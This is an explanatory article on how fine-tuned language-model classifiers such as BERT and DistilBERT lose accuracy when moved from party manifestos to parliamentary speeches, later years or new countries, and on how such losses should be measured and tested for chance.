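# How fine-tuned language models perform on text from a new genre, language, period or country

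## What does it mean to test a fine-tuned classifier on different data?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to filter spam, shops to find complaints in customer reviews, and political scientists to sort the sentences of party programmes by topic. To build one, people label examples by hand, often thousands, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match most of the labels. Labelling is slow and expensive, so anyone who already has a working classifier has good reason to try it on other kinds of text, such as next year's reviews or another country's party programmes.

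A classifier's source data is the labelled text used to fine-tune it, and its target data is the different text it is later applied to. Testing the classifier on different data means labelling some of the target data and counting how often its predictions match those labels. They usually match less often than on the source data.

### From a sentence to a category

Most classifiers of this kind start from a pretrained language model, a neural network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) already have useful values from training on a large amount of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that the later models follow. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers.

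The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a list of 30,000. Each token has its own vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, and the program adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The network then recalculates every token's vector in each of twelve layers, using the vectors of all the other tokens to the left and right, so "bank" in "river bank" ends up with a different vector from "bank" in "bank loan". The program also puts a special marker token, which has no meaning of its own, before the first word. After the last layer, the marker's vector serves as the summary of the whole text.

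Pretraining sets the parameters that do all this. It picks 15% of the tokens at random, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the original tokens a higher probability. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Nobody had to label it, because the correct answers were already in the text.

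To turn the encoder into a classifier, one adds a single layer. Call the marker's vector C, and suppose there are K categories. The new layer holds one vector of weights per category, w₁ to w_K, and computes

P(category k | text) = exp(w_k · C) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · C).

The category with the highest probability is the prediction. For eight topics, the layer adds 8 × 768 = 6,144 new numbers to the 110 million already in the encoder. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the labelled examples, changing all of these numbers, old and new, to raise the probability of the right label. This takes little computing. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for their main set of benchmarks, and they reported that any result in their paper could be replicated in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

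Fine-tuning therefore changes the encoder as well as the layer on top. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker's vector does not meaningfully summarize a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned, which is done on the source data. Some researchers instead freeze the encoder and train only the added layer. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) did this in *Drift Happens* to isolate what pretraining contributes. Results for frozen encoders may not hold for fine-tuned ones.

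### The models and the older baseline

A handful of models recur in this research.

| Model | Languages | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, base and large | English | 12 and 24 | 110 and 340 | 16 GB of books and Wikipedia |
| RoBERTa, base and large | English | 12 and 24 | 125 and 355 | 160 GB, with news and web pages added |
| DistilBERT | English | 6 | 66 | same as BERT |
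| Multilingual BERT | 104 | 12 | 172–177 | Wikipedia |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 104 | 6 | 134 | Wikipedia |
| XLM-R, base and large | 100 | 12 and 24 | 270 and 550 | 2.5 TB of web pages |

RoBERTa uses BERT's design with a better training procedure. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained their model for longer on ten times as much text and dropped BERT's training task that used pairs of passages. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with half of BERT's layers, trained to reproduce BERT's outputs.

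Each multilingual version is a single model for many languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes that model as trained on separate monolingual collections in 104 languages. Hugging Face's *Model Card for DistilBERT base multilingual (cased)* documents the distilled version. XLM-R, from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), extends RoBERTa's approach to 100 languages. Its parameter count is a little misleading because the base version has the same depth and width as BERT base, and about 190 million of its 270 million parameters store its 250,000 tokens, at 768 numbers per token.

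All of these are tiny compared with current chatbots. They remain in use because they run on modest hardware. Holzinger and Colletti were still testing BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT in 2026, alongside a newer encoder, ModernBERT.

Fine-tuned models are usually compared with an older method that uses no pretraining, logistic regression on weighted word counts (TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency"). The program counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring word order, and multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts. The factor is typically log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word found in 500 of them gets a factor of about 0.7, and a word found in 10 gets about 4.6. Logistic regression learns a weight for each word in each category,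 adds up the weighted TF-IDF values for each category, and turns the sums into probabilities with the same formula as BERT's added layer. Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann (2023) compared their fine-tuned models with this baseline in *Classifying multilingual party manifestos*.

The baseline matters for tests on new data because it has an obvious weakness there. It ignores any word absent from the source data. If the labelled examples mention "unemployment" but never "joblessness", the baseline has to classify a sentence about joblessness by its other words. A pretrained encoder was probably trained on text that used both words in similar contexts, and so gives them similar vectors, which is the main reason to expect it to generalize better.

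### Why a random split is not enough

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, train on perhaps 80% of them, and keep the rest for tuning and testing. The test examples are new to the classifier, so memorising the training set does not help. But they come from the same authors, publications and years as the training examples, and the same annotators labelled them, so a classifier can still score well by relying on patterns peculiar to that collection. A random split therefore measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out examples from the source data. A separate test is needed to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on target data that differ systematically from the source. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) observe that random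 splits were the common way to test language systems for decades, but that very high scores on them turned out not to imply robust performance elsewhere.

Even a small change in the data can lower a system's score. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) tested systems on seven language tasks, using both random splits and new samples from similar sources. Scores were higher on the random splits in all seven. One system sorted news headlines into five genres. It removed 68% of the errors that random guessing would make on random splits, but 62% on held-out headlines from the final year of the collection. Another used BERT's vectors to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence from a book had been swapped, and its error reduction fell from 81% to 45% on sentences from a different collection of books. None of the seven systems was a fine-tuned BERT,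 so the results are weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned model's score would drop, but stronger evidence that it would drop.

A random split is still the right test for some purposes. If a researcher labels a random tenth of an archive and wants a program to label the rest, they need to know the program's in-distribution accuracy. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, also concludes that the choice of split depends on the evaluation's purpose.

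### Three ways for data to differ

Suppose X is a text and Y is its correct label. P(X) describes how often each text occurs, P(Y) how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given text. Source and target data can differ in any of these, and a shop that sorts customer messages into praise and complaints could encounter all three differences.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the shop trains its classifier on reviews from its website and then applies it to text messages. The message "gr8 phone luv it" is unlike anything in the source data, but any reader would label it praise whether it appeared in a review or a text message.

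**Label shift** is a change in P(Y). For example, after a company sells a faulty batch of kettles, complaints might rise from one message in ten to one in two, even though customers write their complaints the same way as before.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same text should now get a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

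Papers use different names for these shifts. Hupkes and colleagues call the mascara case "label shift" and mention "concept shift" as the alternative, while Holzinger and Colletti write "concept drift". The categories also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose that "it arrived on Tuesday" appears at the same rate in praise and in complaints. Before the faulty kettles, a message with only those words had a 10% chance of being a complaint; afterwards it has a 50% chance. The words still mean the same thing, but P(Y|X) has changed because the probability that an ambiguous message is a complaint depends on how common complaints are.

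The distinction still matters because it affects what a classifier could achieve in principle. Under pure covariate shift, one correct rule fits both the source and the target data, so a good enough classifier would lose no accuracy. Under concept shift, no classifier that reads only the text can be right on both. It needs either new labels from the target data or an extra input stating where the text comes from ("software", "cosmetics"), which Hupkes and colleagues list as the usual remedies.

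### Genre, language, time and country

When people want to use a classifier on a new kind of text, that text usually differs from the training data in genre, language, period or country. A change of genre might take a classifier from written programmes to transcribed speeches, or from restaurant reviews to laptop reviews. Researchers often say "domain" instead of "genre", though Hupkes and colleagues admit the word has no precise definition. A change of language might mean training on labelled English and testing on German. The word-count baseline is then nearly useless unless someone translates the text first, because it has no weights for German words. A change of period means training on older text and testing on newer. A change of country can leave the language the same, as when a classifier trained on British texts is tested on Irish ones.

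None of these changes fits neatly under one kind of shift. Holzinger and Colletti remark that the shifts rarely occur in isolation, and a move between countries can involve several. P(X) changes because the new country has different parties, institutions, laws and writing habits. P(Y) changes because the country has different concerns, so some topics become more common and others rarer. P(Y|X) can change too, because some words mean something else. In an American text "republican" mostly refers to a party, whereas in an Australian one it is likely to concern the monarchy. Genre, language, period and country can also change together. The speeches that Aßenmacher and colleagues used as their new genre all came from one country and a narrower span of years than the manifestos, with a different mix of topics. When accuracy falls in such a test, any of these differences may have contributed, so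 attributing the fall to genre alone requires further evidence.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the correct label. It hides failures in rare categories, so researchers often report a second score, macro-F1. For a single category, precision is the share of texts assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging there that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

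F1 = 2 × correct / (assigned + true),

where "assigned" counts the texts the classifier put in the category and "true" counts those that belong in it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so that a category with five texts counts as much as one with sixty.

Take 100 sentences on three topics and two imaginary classifiers, A and B.

| Topic | True | A: assigned, correct | A: F1 | B: assigned, correct | B: F1 |
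| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 60 | 64, 54 | 0.87 | 59, 50 | 0.84 |
| Welfare | 35 | 36, 28 | 0.79 | 35, 26 | 0.74 |
| Defence | 5 | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 6, 4 | 0.73 |

A labels 82 sentences correctly and B labels 80, so A has higher accuracy. But B has a higher macro-F1, 0.77 compared with 0.55, because A never labels a sentence as defence. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 is often smaller than A's. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, gives an example with 80.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 75.7%, where the classifier finds half of the items in its weakest category.

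A single error can change macro-F1 sharply when a category is small. If B mislabelled one more defence sentence as economy, its accuracy would fall by one point and its macro-F1 by more than four. The name macro-F1 is also used for two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One is the average given above, and the other averages precision and recall over the categories and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, and the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

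A low macro-F1 on the source data can be an early warning that accuracy will fall on new data. Suppose that A and B move to target data in which 30 sentences in 100 are about defence, 40 about the economy and 30 about welfare. If each classifier still correctly labels the same share of each topic's sentences as before, the only change is label shift. B's accuracy stays at about 80%, but A's falls from 82% to 60%.

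## What happened when classifiers trained on party manifestos were tested elsewhere?

Aßenmacher and colleagues trained classifiers on party manifestos and then tested them on another genre, later years and countries missing from the training data. All the tests used the same eight categories, so the drops in accuracy can be compared. For models trained on a single language, accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points on parliamentary speeches, by roughly 6 to 9 points on manifestos from a new country, and by less than 1.5 points on manifestos from the following four years.

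### The manifestos and their labels

The Manifesto Project collects the programmes that parties publish before elections. Its database covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries, starting in 1945. Trained coders split each programme into quasi-sentences, which make one statement each. Most are ordinary sentences, but coders divide long sentences that make several claims. They then give each quasi-sentence one of 54 codes, which the project groups into eight broad topics. For example, "and reduce global warming emissions" has the code for environmental protection, under the topic "welfare and quality of life". "We can't afford another dose of Labour" has the code for political authority, under "political system".

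Both examples come from *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts* (Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli, 2021), the study that Aßenmacher and colleagues set out to extend. The paper also cites an earlier test by Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, in which coders labelled 179 quasi-sentences from a British and a New Zealand manifesto. Even after the researchers merged the codes into three broad groups, the coders matched the project's master version only 59% to 70% of the time. A classifier that agrees with the project's labels 69% of the time is therefore doing better than it may seem.

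### The earlier test on speeches

Osnabrügge and colleagues wanted to know how New Zealand's 1993 electoral reform had changed what members of parliament talked about. They had 290,456 speeches from 1987 to 2002, without topic labels. Labelling enough of them to train a classifier would have been expensive, so they trained one on 115,410 English-language manifesto statements that were already labelled. The manifestos were from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, between 1984 and 2018. The classifier was logistic regression on TF-IDF values for phrases of up to three words.

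Testing the classifier on speeches still required labelling some of them. The Manifesto Project's coder for New Zealand read a random sample of 4,165 and assigned one topic to each whole speech, which took 52.5 hours, or about 45 seconds per speech. With eight topics, the classifier's accuracy was 0.641 on held-out manifesto statements and 0.507 on the speeches. Always choosing the most common topic would have scored 0.31 and 0.26.

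Three more coders labelled 250 of the same speeches and agreed with the first coder only 64% of the time. They were not experts on New Zealand politics, which may have lowered the figure, but the disagreement still suggests that many speeches have no single obvious topic and that a realistic target for a classifier is well below 100%.

Osnabrügge and colleagues also trained a version with 44 narrower topics, whose accuracy fell from 0.538 on manifestos to 0.410 on speeches. The losses varied widely between topics. Accuracy barely changed on education, from 0.769 to 0.746, and rose slightly on law and order, but it fell from 0.704 to 0.398 on technology and infrastructure. On constitutional questions it fell from 0.252 to 0.012, with only about 2 of 162 speeches correctly labelled. Ten rare topics scored zero. Topics with higher accuracy on manifestos also tended to have higher accuracy on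 speeches, with a correlation of 0.79, so a researcher could have guessed from the manifesto results which topics would be least reliable.

To study the reform, they used political authority, one of the topics that transferred well, and found that its average probability rose by about three percentage points from a base of 13%. They also tested the eight-topic classifier on 150 speeches from the US House of Representatives, where its accuracy was 0.520, close to the New Zealand figure.

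### Training sets and test sets

Aßenmacher and colleagues kept the eight topics and the labelled speeches but replaced the word counts with fine-tuned language models. They downloaded the manifestos again because the earlier data set did not record the year or country of each statement. They took 114,523 English quasi-sentences from the project's 2018 release, trained on a random 80%, used 10% for tuning and kept 10% as the in-distribution test. They did the same for German, French and the whole collection in 38 languages. The manifestos from 2019 to 2022 came from a later release.

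| Training data | Training sentences | Random test | 2019–2022 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91,618 | 11,452 | 27,764 |
| German | 104,710 | 13,089 | 30,542 |
| French | 17,885 | 2,236 | 343 |
| 38 languages | 796,806 | 99,601 | size not given |

For English, they fine-tuned both BERT and DistilBERT. DistilBERT took 38 minutes per pass through the training data, against 71 for BERT, and scored nearly as well, so they used it for most of the other experiments. No French DistilBERT was available, so they used FlauBERT, a French model of the same family as BERT. It is unclear which size they used, because the paper names the small version, but the model Aßenmacher released, *flaubert_base_cased-manifesto-2018*, is named after the larger one.

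### From manifestos to speeches

The speeches produced the largest losses. The drops below come from subtracting the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy: manifestos | Accuracy: speeches | Drop | Macro-F1: manifestos | Macro-F1: speeches | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | 0.506 | 13.5 | 0.520 | 0.447 | 7.2 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.561 | 13.6 | 0.584 | 0.505 | 8.0 |
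| DistilBERT | 0.687 | 0.567 | 12.0 | 0.569 | 0.503 | 6.7 |

Aßenmacher and colleagues report smaller macro-F1 drops for two of these models (5.9 points for TF-IDF and 5.7 for DistilBERT), but those figures do not match their own scores.

BERT was more accurate than the word counts, by 5.6 points on manifestos and 5.5 on speeches. If pretraining helped BERT mainly by letting it handle words that never occurred in the labelled manifestos, its lead should have grown on speeches, which should contain many such words. DistilBERT's lead did grow, from 4.5 points on manifestos to 6.1 on speeches.

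That difference between BERT and DistilBERT is probably not worth explaining, because it went the other way in an earlier version of the study with a slightly different set-up. *Domain transfer across country, time and modality in multiclass-classification of political texts* (Sauter, 2022) used variants of the two models that ignore capital letters and fine-tuned them for up to five passes over the training data. BERT lost 12.5 points on the speeches, DistilBERT 13.1 and TF-IDF 14.3.

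Sauter also tested two methods that had no pretraining and learned only from the manifestos. One combined Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word, with a network that reads the words in order, and it lost 14.0 points. The other, Doc2Vec, which learns one vector for a whole text, lost 19.0. Every method in both versions of the study lost at least 12 points.

Neither the country nor the period was new to these classifiers. New Zealand supplied more of the English manifesto text than any other country, and the speeches fall within the years the manifestos cover. The explanation must be some other difference between the manifestos and the speeches.

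One difference between manifesto statements and speeches is length. The median statement has 19 words and the median speech has 66. The longest speech has 4,306, far more than BERT can process at once. A speech of several paragraphs can also cover more than one topic but has only one topic label, which Osnabrügge and colleagues suggest as a reason for their own classifier's lower accuracy.

The topics also occur in very different proportions. Sauter reports the counts, along with DistilBERT's F1 score for each topic.

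| Topic | Share of manifesto test set | Share of speeches | F1: manifestos | F1: speeches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare and quality of life | 31% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Economy | 25% | 17% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Fabric of society (crime, national identity, morality) | 11% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Political system | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Social groups | 10% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| External relations | 7% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
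| Freedom and democracy | 5% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| No topic | 1% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 0.687 on the manifestos to 0.567 on the speeches, partly because the speeches contain more of the topics it classifies badly. Welfare and the economy, which it classifies well, make up 57% of the manifesto test set but only 36% of the speeches. The share of "political system" and "freedom and democracy", which it classifies badly, rises from 15% to 39%. If DistilBERT had recognised each topic as often as before, this change alone would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.60, based on its published recall for each topic and the speeches' topic mix.

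In many of the remaining errors, the classifier assigns "political system" to a speech about something else. Of 720 speeches on the economy, the word-count classifier of Osnabrügge and colleagues labelled 389 correctly and put 180 under "political system". Aßenmacher and colleagues found the same tendency in DistilBERT, even for welfare and the economy, and it was worse for small topics such as "freedom and democracy".

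The 44-topic labels offer a likely reason. Of the 1,068 speeches under "political system", 775 are coded as political authority, which covers statements about which party is fit to govern. Members of parliament attack the other side's competence whatever the subject of the debate. A speech that condemns the government's budget could reasonably go under "political system" or under the subject being debated, and the classifier will sometimes choose the one that the coder did not. The F1 score for "political system" held up at 0.56, partly because the topic is so common in the speeches that a prediction of it is more likely to be right there than in the manifestos, even if the classifier predicts it too often.

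In the published study, none of the models trained on a single language correctly identified any "no topic" texts in any test. Sauter's DistilBERT found a few in the manifestos and none in the speeches. Coders use this category for text that fits no other category, so its texts may have little in common for a model to learn. These errors have little effect on accuracy because the category is rare, but it makes up one-eighth of the macro-F1 score. English DistilBERT's macro-F1 on manifestos is 0.569 with "no topic" included, and the average over the other seven topics is 0.651.

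Someone who needs to classify speeches by topic might therefore do better to label some speeches and train on those. Wang (2023), in *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on part of the small set of labelled speeches. Models trained on 10% of the set, a little over 400 of its 4,165 speeches, beat the classifiers trained on the much larger set of manifestos, and models trained on 70% beat them by 27%. The New Zealand coder could have labelled those 400 or so speeches in about five hours.

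### From past manifestos to later ones

The manifestos from 2019 to 2022 were much easier for the classifiers than the speeches.

| Model | Accuracy: up to 2018 | Accuracy: 2019–2022 | Drop | Macro-F1 drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, English | 0.698 | 0.684 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| DistilBERT, English | 0.687 | 0.678 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DistilBERT, German | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| FlauBERT, French | 0.609 | 0.609 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
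| DistilBERT, 38 languages | 0.675 | 0.631 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

Aßenmacher and colleagues found the English and German results interesting because the period brought new subjects, including the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Broad categories may have helped. A sentence about vaccines is likely to mention hospitals or patients, and the classifier would already have learned from earlier manifestos to put those under welfare. A classifier trained on narrower topics might have lost accuracy sooner, but the researchers did not test one.

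Sauter got a similar result with an earlier release of the data, which ended in 2021. On 20,970 new English sentences, DistilBERT's accuracy fell 1.8 points, from 0.693 to 0.675. Across the two versions of the study, the English models lost about one to two points.

The English training data span more than three decades, and the test data extend only four years beyond them. Many of the later manifestos presumably come from parties whose earlier manifestos were in the training set, and parties may reuse their own wording. The results support using such a classifier at the next election, but they don't show how well it would work at an election twenty years away.

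The French row deserves little weight because it is based on only 343 test sentences, so its accuracy could easily be five points too high or too low by chance. Its macro-F1 is even less reliable, because the rarest topics can have only a handful of sentences each.

### Leaving out a country

To test transfer between countries, Aßenmacher and colleagues grouped the manifestos by language. Within each language, they trained a model on the manifestos from all countries but one and tested it on all the manifestos from the remaining country. They repeated this for each country, fine-tuning seven English models, five German and four French.

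The table gives their English results. The last column, from Sauter's version of the experiment, shows how much accuracy fell for each country compared with a model whose training data included it.

| Country left out | Sentences | Accuracy | Loss in Sauter's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 18,480 | 0.630 | 11.9 |
| New Zealand | 28,561 | 0.627 | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 21,836 | 0.608 | 6.4 |
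| South Africa | 6,423 | 0.600 | 9.6 |
| Ireland | 25,357 | 0.596 | 7.9 |
| Canada | 3,047 | 0.583 | 5.0 |
| United States | 10,819 | 0.574 | 6.1 |

The average accuracy is 0.603, 8.4 points below English DistilBERT's in-distribution score. The gap is 7.7 points when each country is weighted by its number of sentences. Either way, accuracy fell far more on a new country than on four new years. Aßenmacher and colleagues do not develop this comparison and concentrate on the differences between countries.

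Accuracy on a country left out of training can be low without having fallen much. In Sauter's version, American manifestos were the hardest to classify even when the training data included some, with an accuracy of 0.62, and leaving them out lowered it by only six points. Accuracy on Australian manifestos fell the most of the seven countries, from 0.75 to 0.63, though it was the highest in both tests.

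The "no topic" category makes the macro-F1 scores by country less useful. Canada has the highest macro-F1 of the English-speaking countries, 0.544, despite having the second-lowest accuracy. Sauter explains that Canada's manifestos contain no "no topic" sentences, so its average covers seven topics and leaves out the one that the classifier always gets wrong. Counting that topic as a zero would lower Canada's score to 0.476, level with New Zealand's and almost the lowest.

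The German results vary less. Accuracy ranged from 0.570 on the German-language manifestos from Italy to 0.611 on Luxembourg's and averaged 0.594, which is 6.5 points below the in-distribution score. Aßenmacher and colleagues suggest that these countries have similar political systems and are geographically and culturally close, though they leave the question to political scientists.

The published French average is misleading because it gives four countries equal weight, although Switzerland has only 19 sentences and France has 8,290. The model got 14 of the Swiss sentences right, and the resulting score of 0.737 raises the average to 0.570, only 3.9 points below the in-distribution score. Without Switzerland, the average is 0.514 (France 0.562, Luxembourg 0.518, Canada 0.463), a loss of 9.4 points. French then has the largest country loss of the three languages instead of the smallest.

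Not all of these losses are due to the country itself. Leaving out New Zealand also removes a quarter of the English training data, and leaving out Germany removes almost half of the German data. Leaving out a country usually leaves out its coder too, because the Manifesto Project tends to employ one per country. If the Australian coder had a habit of putting certain borderline statements under "economy", a model trained on the other six countries could not have learned it.

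The in-distribution scores may be inflated, but that probably doesn't explain most of the eight-point loss on a new country. A random split puts quasi-sentences from the same manifesto in both the training and test sets, so a model may be trained on the first half of a sentence and tested on the second. Manifestos from a new country don't offer this advantage, but neither did the 2019–2022 manifestos, on which the English and German models lost at most a point and a half. This suggests the advantage is small, unless the later manifestos happened to be easier to classify.

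### One model for 38 languages

The multilingual DistilBERT was trained on a random 80% of the whole collection and reached an accuracy of 0.675 on the held-out 10%. English DistilBERT scored 0.687, but on English text only, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The multilingual model was the only one in the published study to recognise any "no topic" sentences. It found 14% of them, and 41% of its "no topic" predictions were correct. This accounts for its higher macro-F1 on the random test (0.594 against 0.569 for English DistilBERT), because the two models' average F1 on the other seven topics is almost the same, at 0.649 and 0.651.

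The multilingual model did worse on the later manifestos than the models trained on one language, losing 4.4 points of accuracy. The reason is unclear because Aßenmacher and colleagues do not report which countries and languages were in that test set. The collection grew from about 996,000 sentences to 1.5 million between the two releases, and the project regularly adds countries, so some of the model's loss may be due to new countries rather than the passage of time.

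Aßenmacher and colleagues call the multilingual approach promising, and it may well be for classifying more text in languages that have labelled manifestos. But their random split put all 38 languages into the training data, so they did not test whether a model can classify text in a language for which it had no labelled examples (zero-shot cross-lingual transfer).

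## How should the loss be measured?

BERT's accuracy was 13.6 points lower on speeches than on manifestos. This figure would change if the loss were calculated as a ratio instead of a difference, or from a baseline other than the manifesto score. It also has a margin of error, because the sample of speeches is limited and training is partly random.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and level

The absolute drop is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, and the relative drop is that difference divided by the in-distribution score. One can also calculate how much the share of errors grew, or compare models by level, which is the out-of-distribution score alone. These measures lead to different conclusions about two of the models that Aßenmacher and colleagues tested.

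| | TF-IDF | BERT | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on manifestos | 0.641 | 0.698 | BERT |
| Accuracy on speeches (level) | 0.506 | 0.561 | BERT |
| Absolute drop | 13.5 points | 13.6 points | TF-IDF, barely |
| Relative drop | 21.1% | 19.6% | BERT |
| Growth in errors | 38% | 45% | TF-IDF |

The two models lost almost the same number of accuracy points. BERT started with higher accuracy, so its loss is a smaller share of its original accuracy but a larger share of its original error rate. Someone choosing between the two for speeches only needs to compare their accuracy on speeches, where BERT leads by 5.5 points.

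A drop in accuracy is useful for judging how far to discount a published score, but it is a poor guide to a model's quality. A program that labelled every text "welfare and quality of life" would be right on 31% of the manifesto test set and 19% of the speeches, a drop of 12 points, the same as DistilBERT's.

The choice of measure also affects published rankings. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 19 models on eight standard English tasks and tested them on 15 outside data sets. They ranked the models' robustness by relative drop, which put T5-small fifth and ELECTRA-base fifteenth. But ELECTRA-base had a higher average score on the outside data than T5-small, 67.8 compared with 65.4.

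### Is the new data simply harder?

If we measure the loss by subtracting a manifesto-trained model's score on speeches from its score on manifestos, we assume that a good classifier should do equally well on both. But speeches may be harder to classify, in which case even a model trained on speeches would score lower on them than the manifesto-trained model does on manifestos. The only way to find out is to train a model on speeches.

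Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define two drops accordingly:

source drop = (trained on source, tested on source) − (trained on source, tested on target)

target drop = (trained on target, tested on target) − (trained on source, tested on target)

The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the in-distribution scores (source minus target). This difference reflects how much harder the target data are. Studies of change over time make similar comparisons, called deterioration and adaptation.

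Calderon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that scores 90 on its own domain, A, and 75 on two others, B and C. The source drop is 15 points in both cases. If a model trained on B scores 80 on B, only 5 of the 15 points come from the shift, and the other 10 arise because B is harder than A. If a model trained on C scores 70 on C, the model trained on A does better there, and the shift has caused no loss.

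The source drop can also hide a loss. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It was right 75.4% of the time on new reviews from those four categories and 75.2% of the time on clothing reviews, a source drop of only 0.2 points. But a BERT model fine-tuned on clothing reviews was right 83.0% of the time on them, so training on the other categories lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. The source drop hid this loss because ratings are easier to predict for clothing reviews. The same comparison gave a loss of two points for pet supplies and little or none for most other categories, although some of the category-specific models had less training data and might have scored higher with more.

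WILDS is Koh and colleagues' collection of ten data sets for studying distribution shifts. They argue that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores should come from the same test data, so that difficulty cannot explain the gap. Ideally, one would train a second model entirely on target data, with as many examples as the first. None of the ten data sets had enough target data for that. For four of them, the researchers instead replaced some source examples with target examples, kept the training set about the same size, and tested the new model on the remaining target data. This can understate the loss, because a single model has to fit both kinds of data. It also shows whether one model can fit both, which a strong concept shift would prevent.

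All four of those data sets consist of images. For the two data sets of ordinary prose, online comments and product reviews, Koh and colleagues compared average accuracy with accuracy on the groups or reviewers where the model did worst, because the individual groups were too small to train on. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the shift and how much comes from some text being harder to classify.

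In the manifesto research, which country appears to lose most depends on the baseline. If the loss is measured from DistilBERT's overall in-distribution accuracy, the United States has the largest loss of the seven English-speaking countries (11.2 points) and Australia the smallest (5.6). Sauter's comparison, which used a separate baseline for each country, almost reverses that order.

In *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, Wang fine-tuned models on the speeches themselves. These models beat the classifiers trained on manifestos, so the loss can't be due only to the speeches being harder to classify. However, one coder labelled all the speeches, and part of the models' advantage could come from learning that coder's habits.

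Human performance is another rough guide to difficulty. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few source examples, then asked them to label 1,000 examples from each outside data set. The annotators averaged 87.1 on the source data and 80.1 on the outside data. ELECTRA-large, the best model, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. If the added difficulty of the outside data lowers models' scores as much as people's, it accounts for about half of ELECTRA-large's loss.

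The effect of difficulty varies by task. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. Differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variance in fine-tuned models' source drops in natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), but only 34% for the sentiment of reviews. Averaging over every pair of domains cancels out these differences, because each domain serves equally often as source and target.

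Most benchmarks don't cover every pair, and some use test sets on which models are known to do badly. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the BOSS benchmark includes its outside data sets partly because a baseline model does much worse on them. Koh and colleagues likewise left out data sets with small drops in performance. Average losses on such benchmarks are probably larger than a user would see on a typical new collection of text.

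### How much could be chance?

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy has a standard error. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent texts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For BERT on the 4,165 speeches, that is

√(0.561 × 0.439 / 4,165) = 0.0077,

or about 0.8 points. The true accuracy could easily be 1.5 points higher or lower. DistilBERT beat BERT on the speeches by only 0.6 points, which is no evidence that it is better.

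Both models labelled the same speeches, so a more sensitive test is to compare them only on the speeches that one labelled correctly and the other did not. DistilBERT got 23 more of these right. If the models were equally good, each of these speeches would be like a coin toss, and the lead would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their number. A lead of 23 would be surprising only if there were fewer than about 140 of them, or 3% of all the speeches. Aßenmacher and colleagues don't report the number, but two models that each get more than 40% of the speeches wrong very likely differ on more than 3%.

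The fall from manifestos to speeches is far too large to be due to chance. BERT's drop is 13.6 points, give or take 1.7 for sampling error in both scores. The drops on manifestos from 2019 to 2022 are less certain. They are 1.4 points for BERT and 0.8 for DistilBERT, each give or take 1.0, so DistilBERT may have lost nothing.

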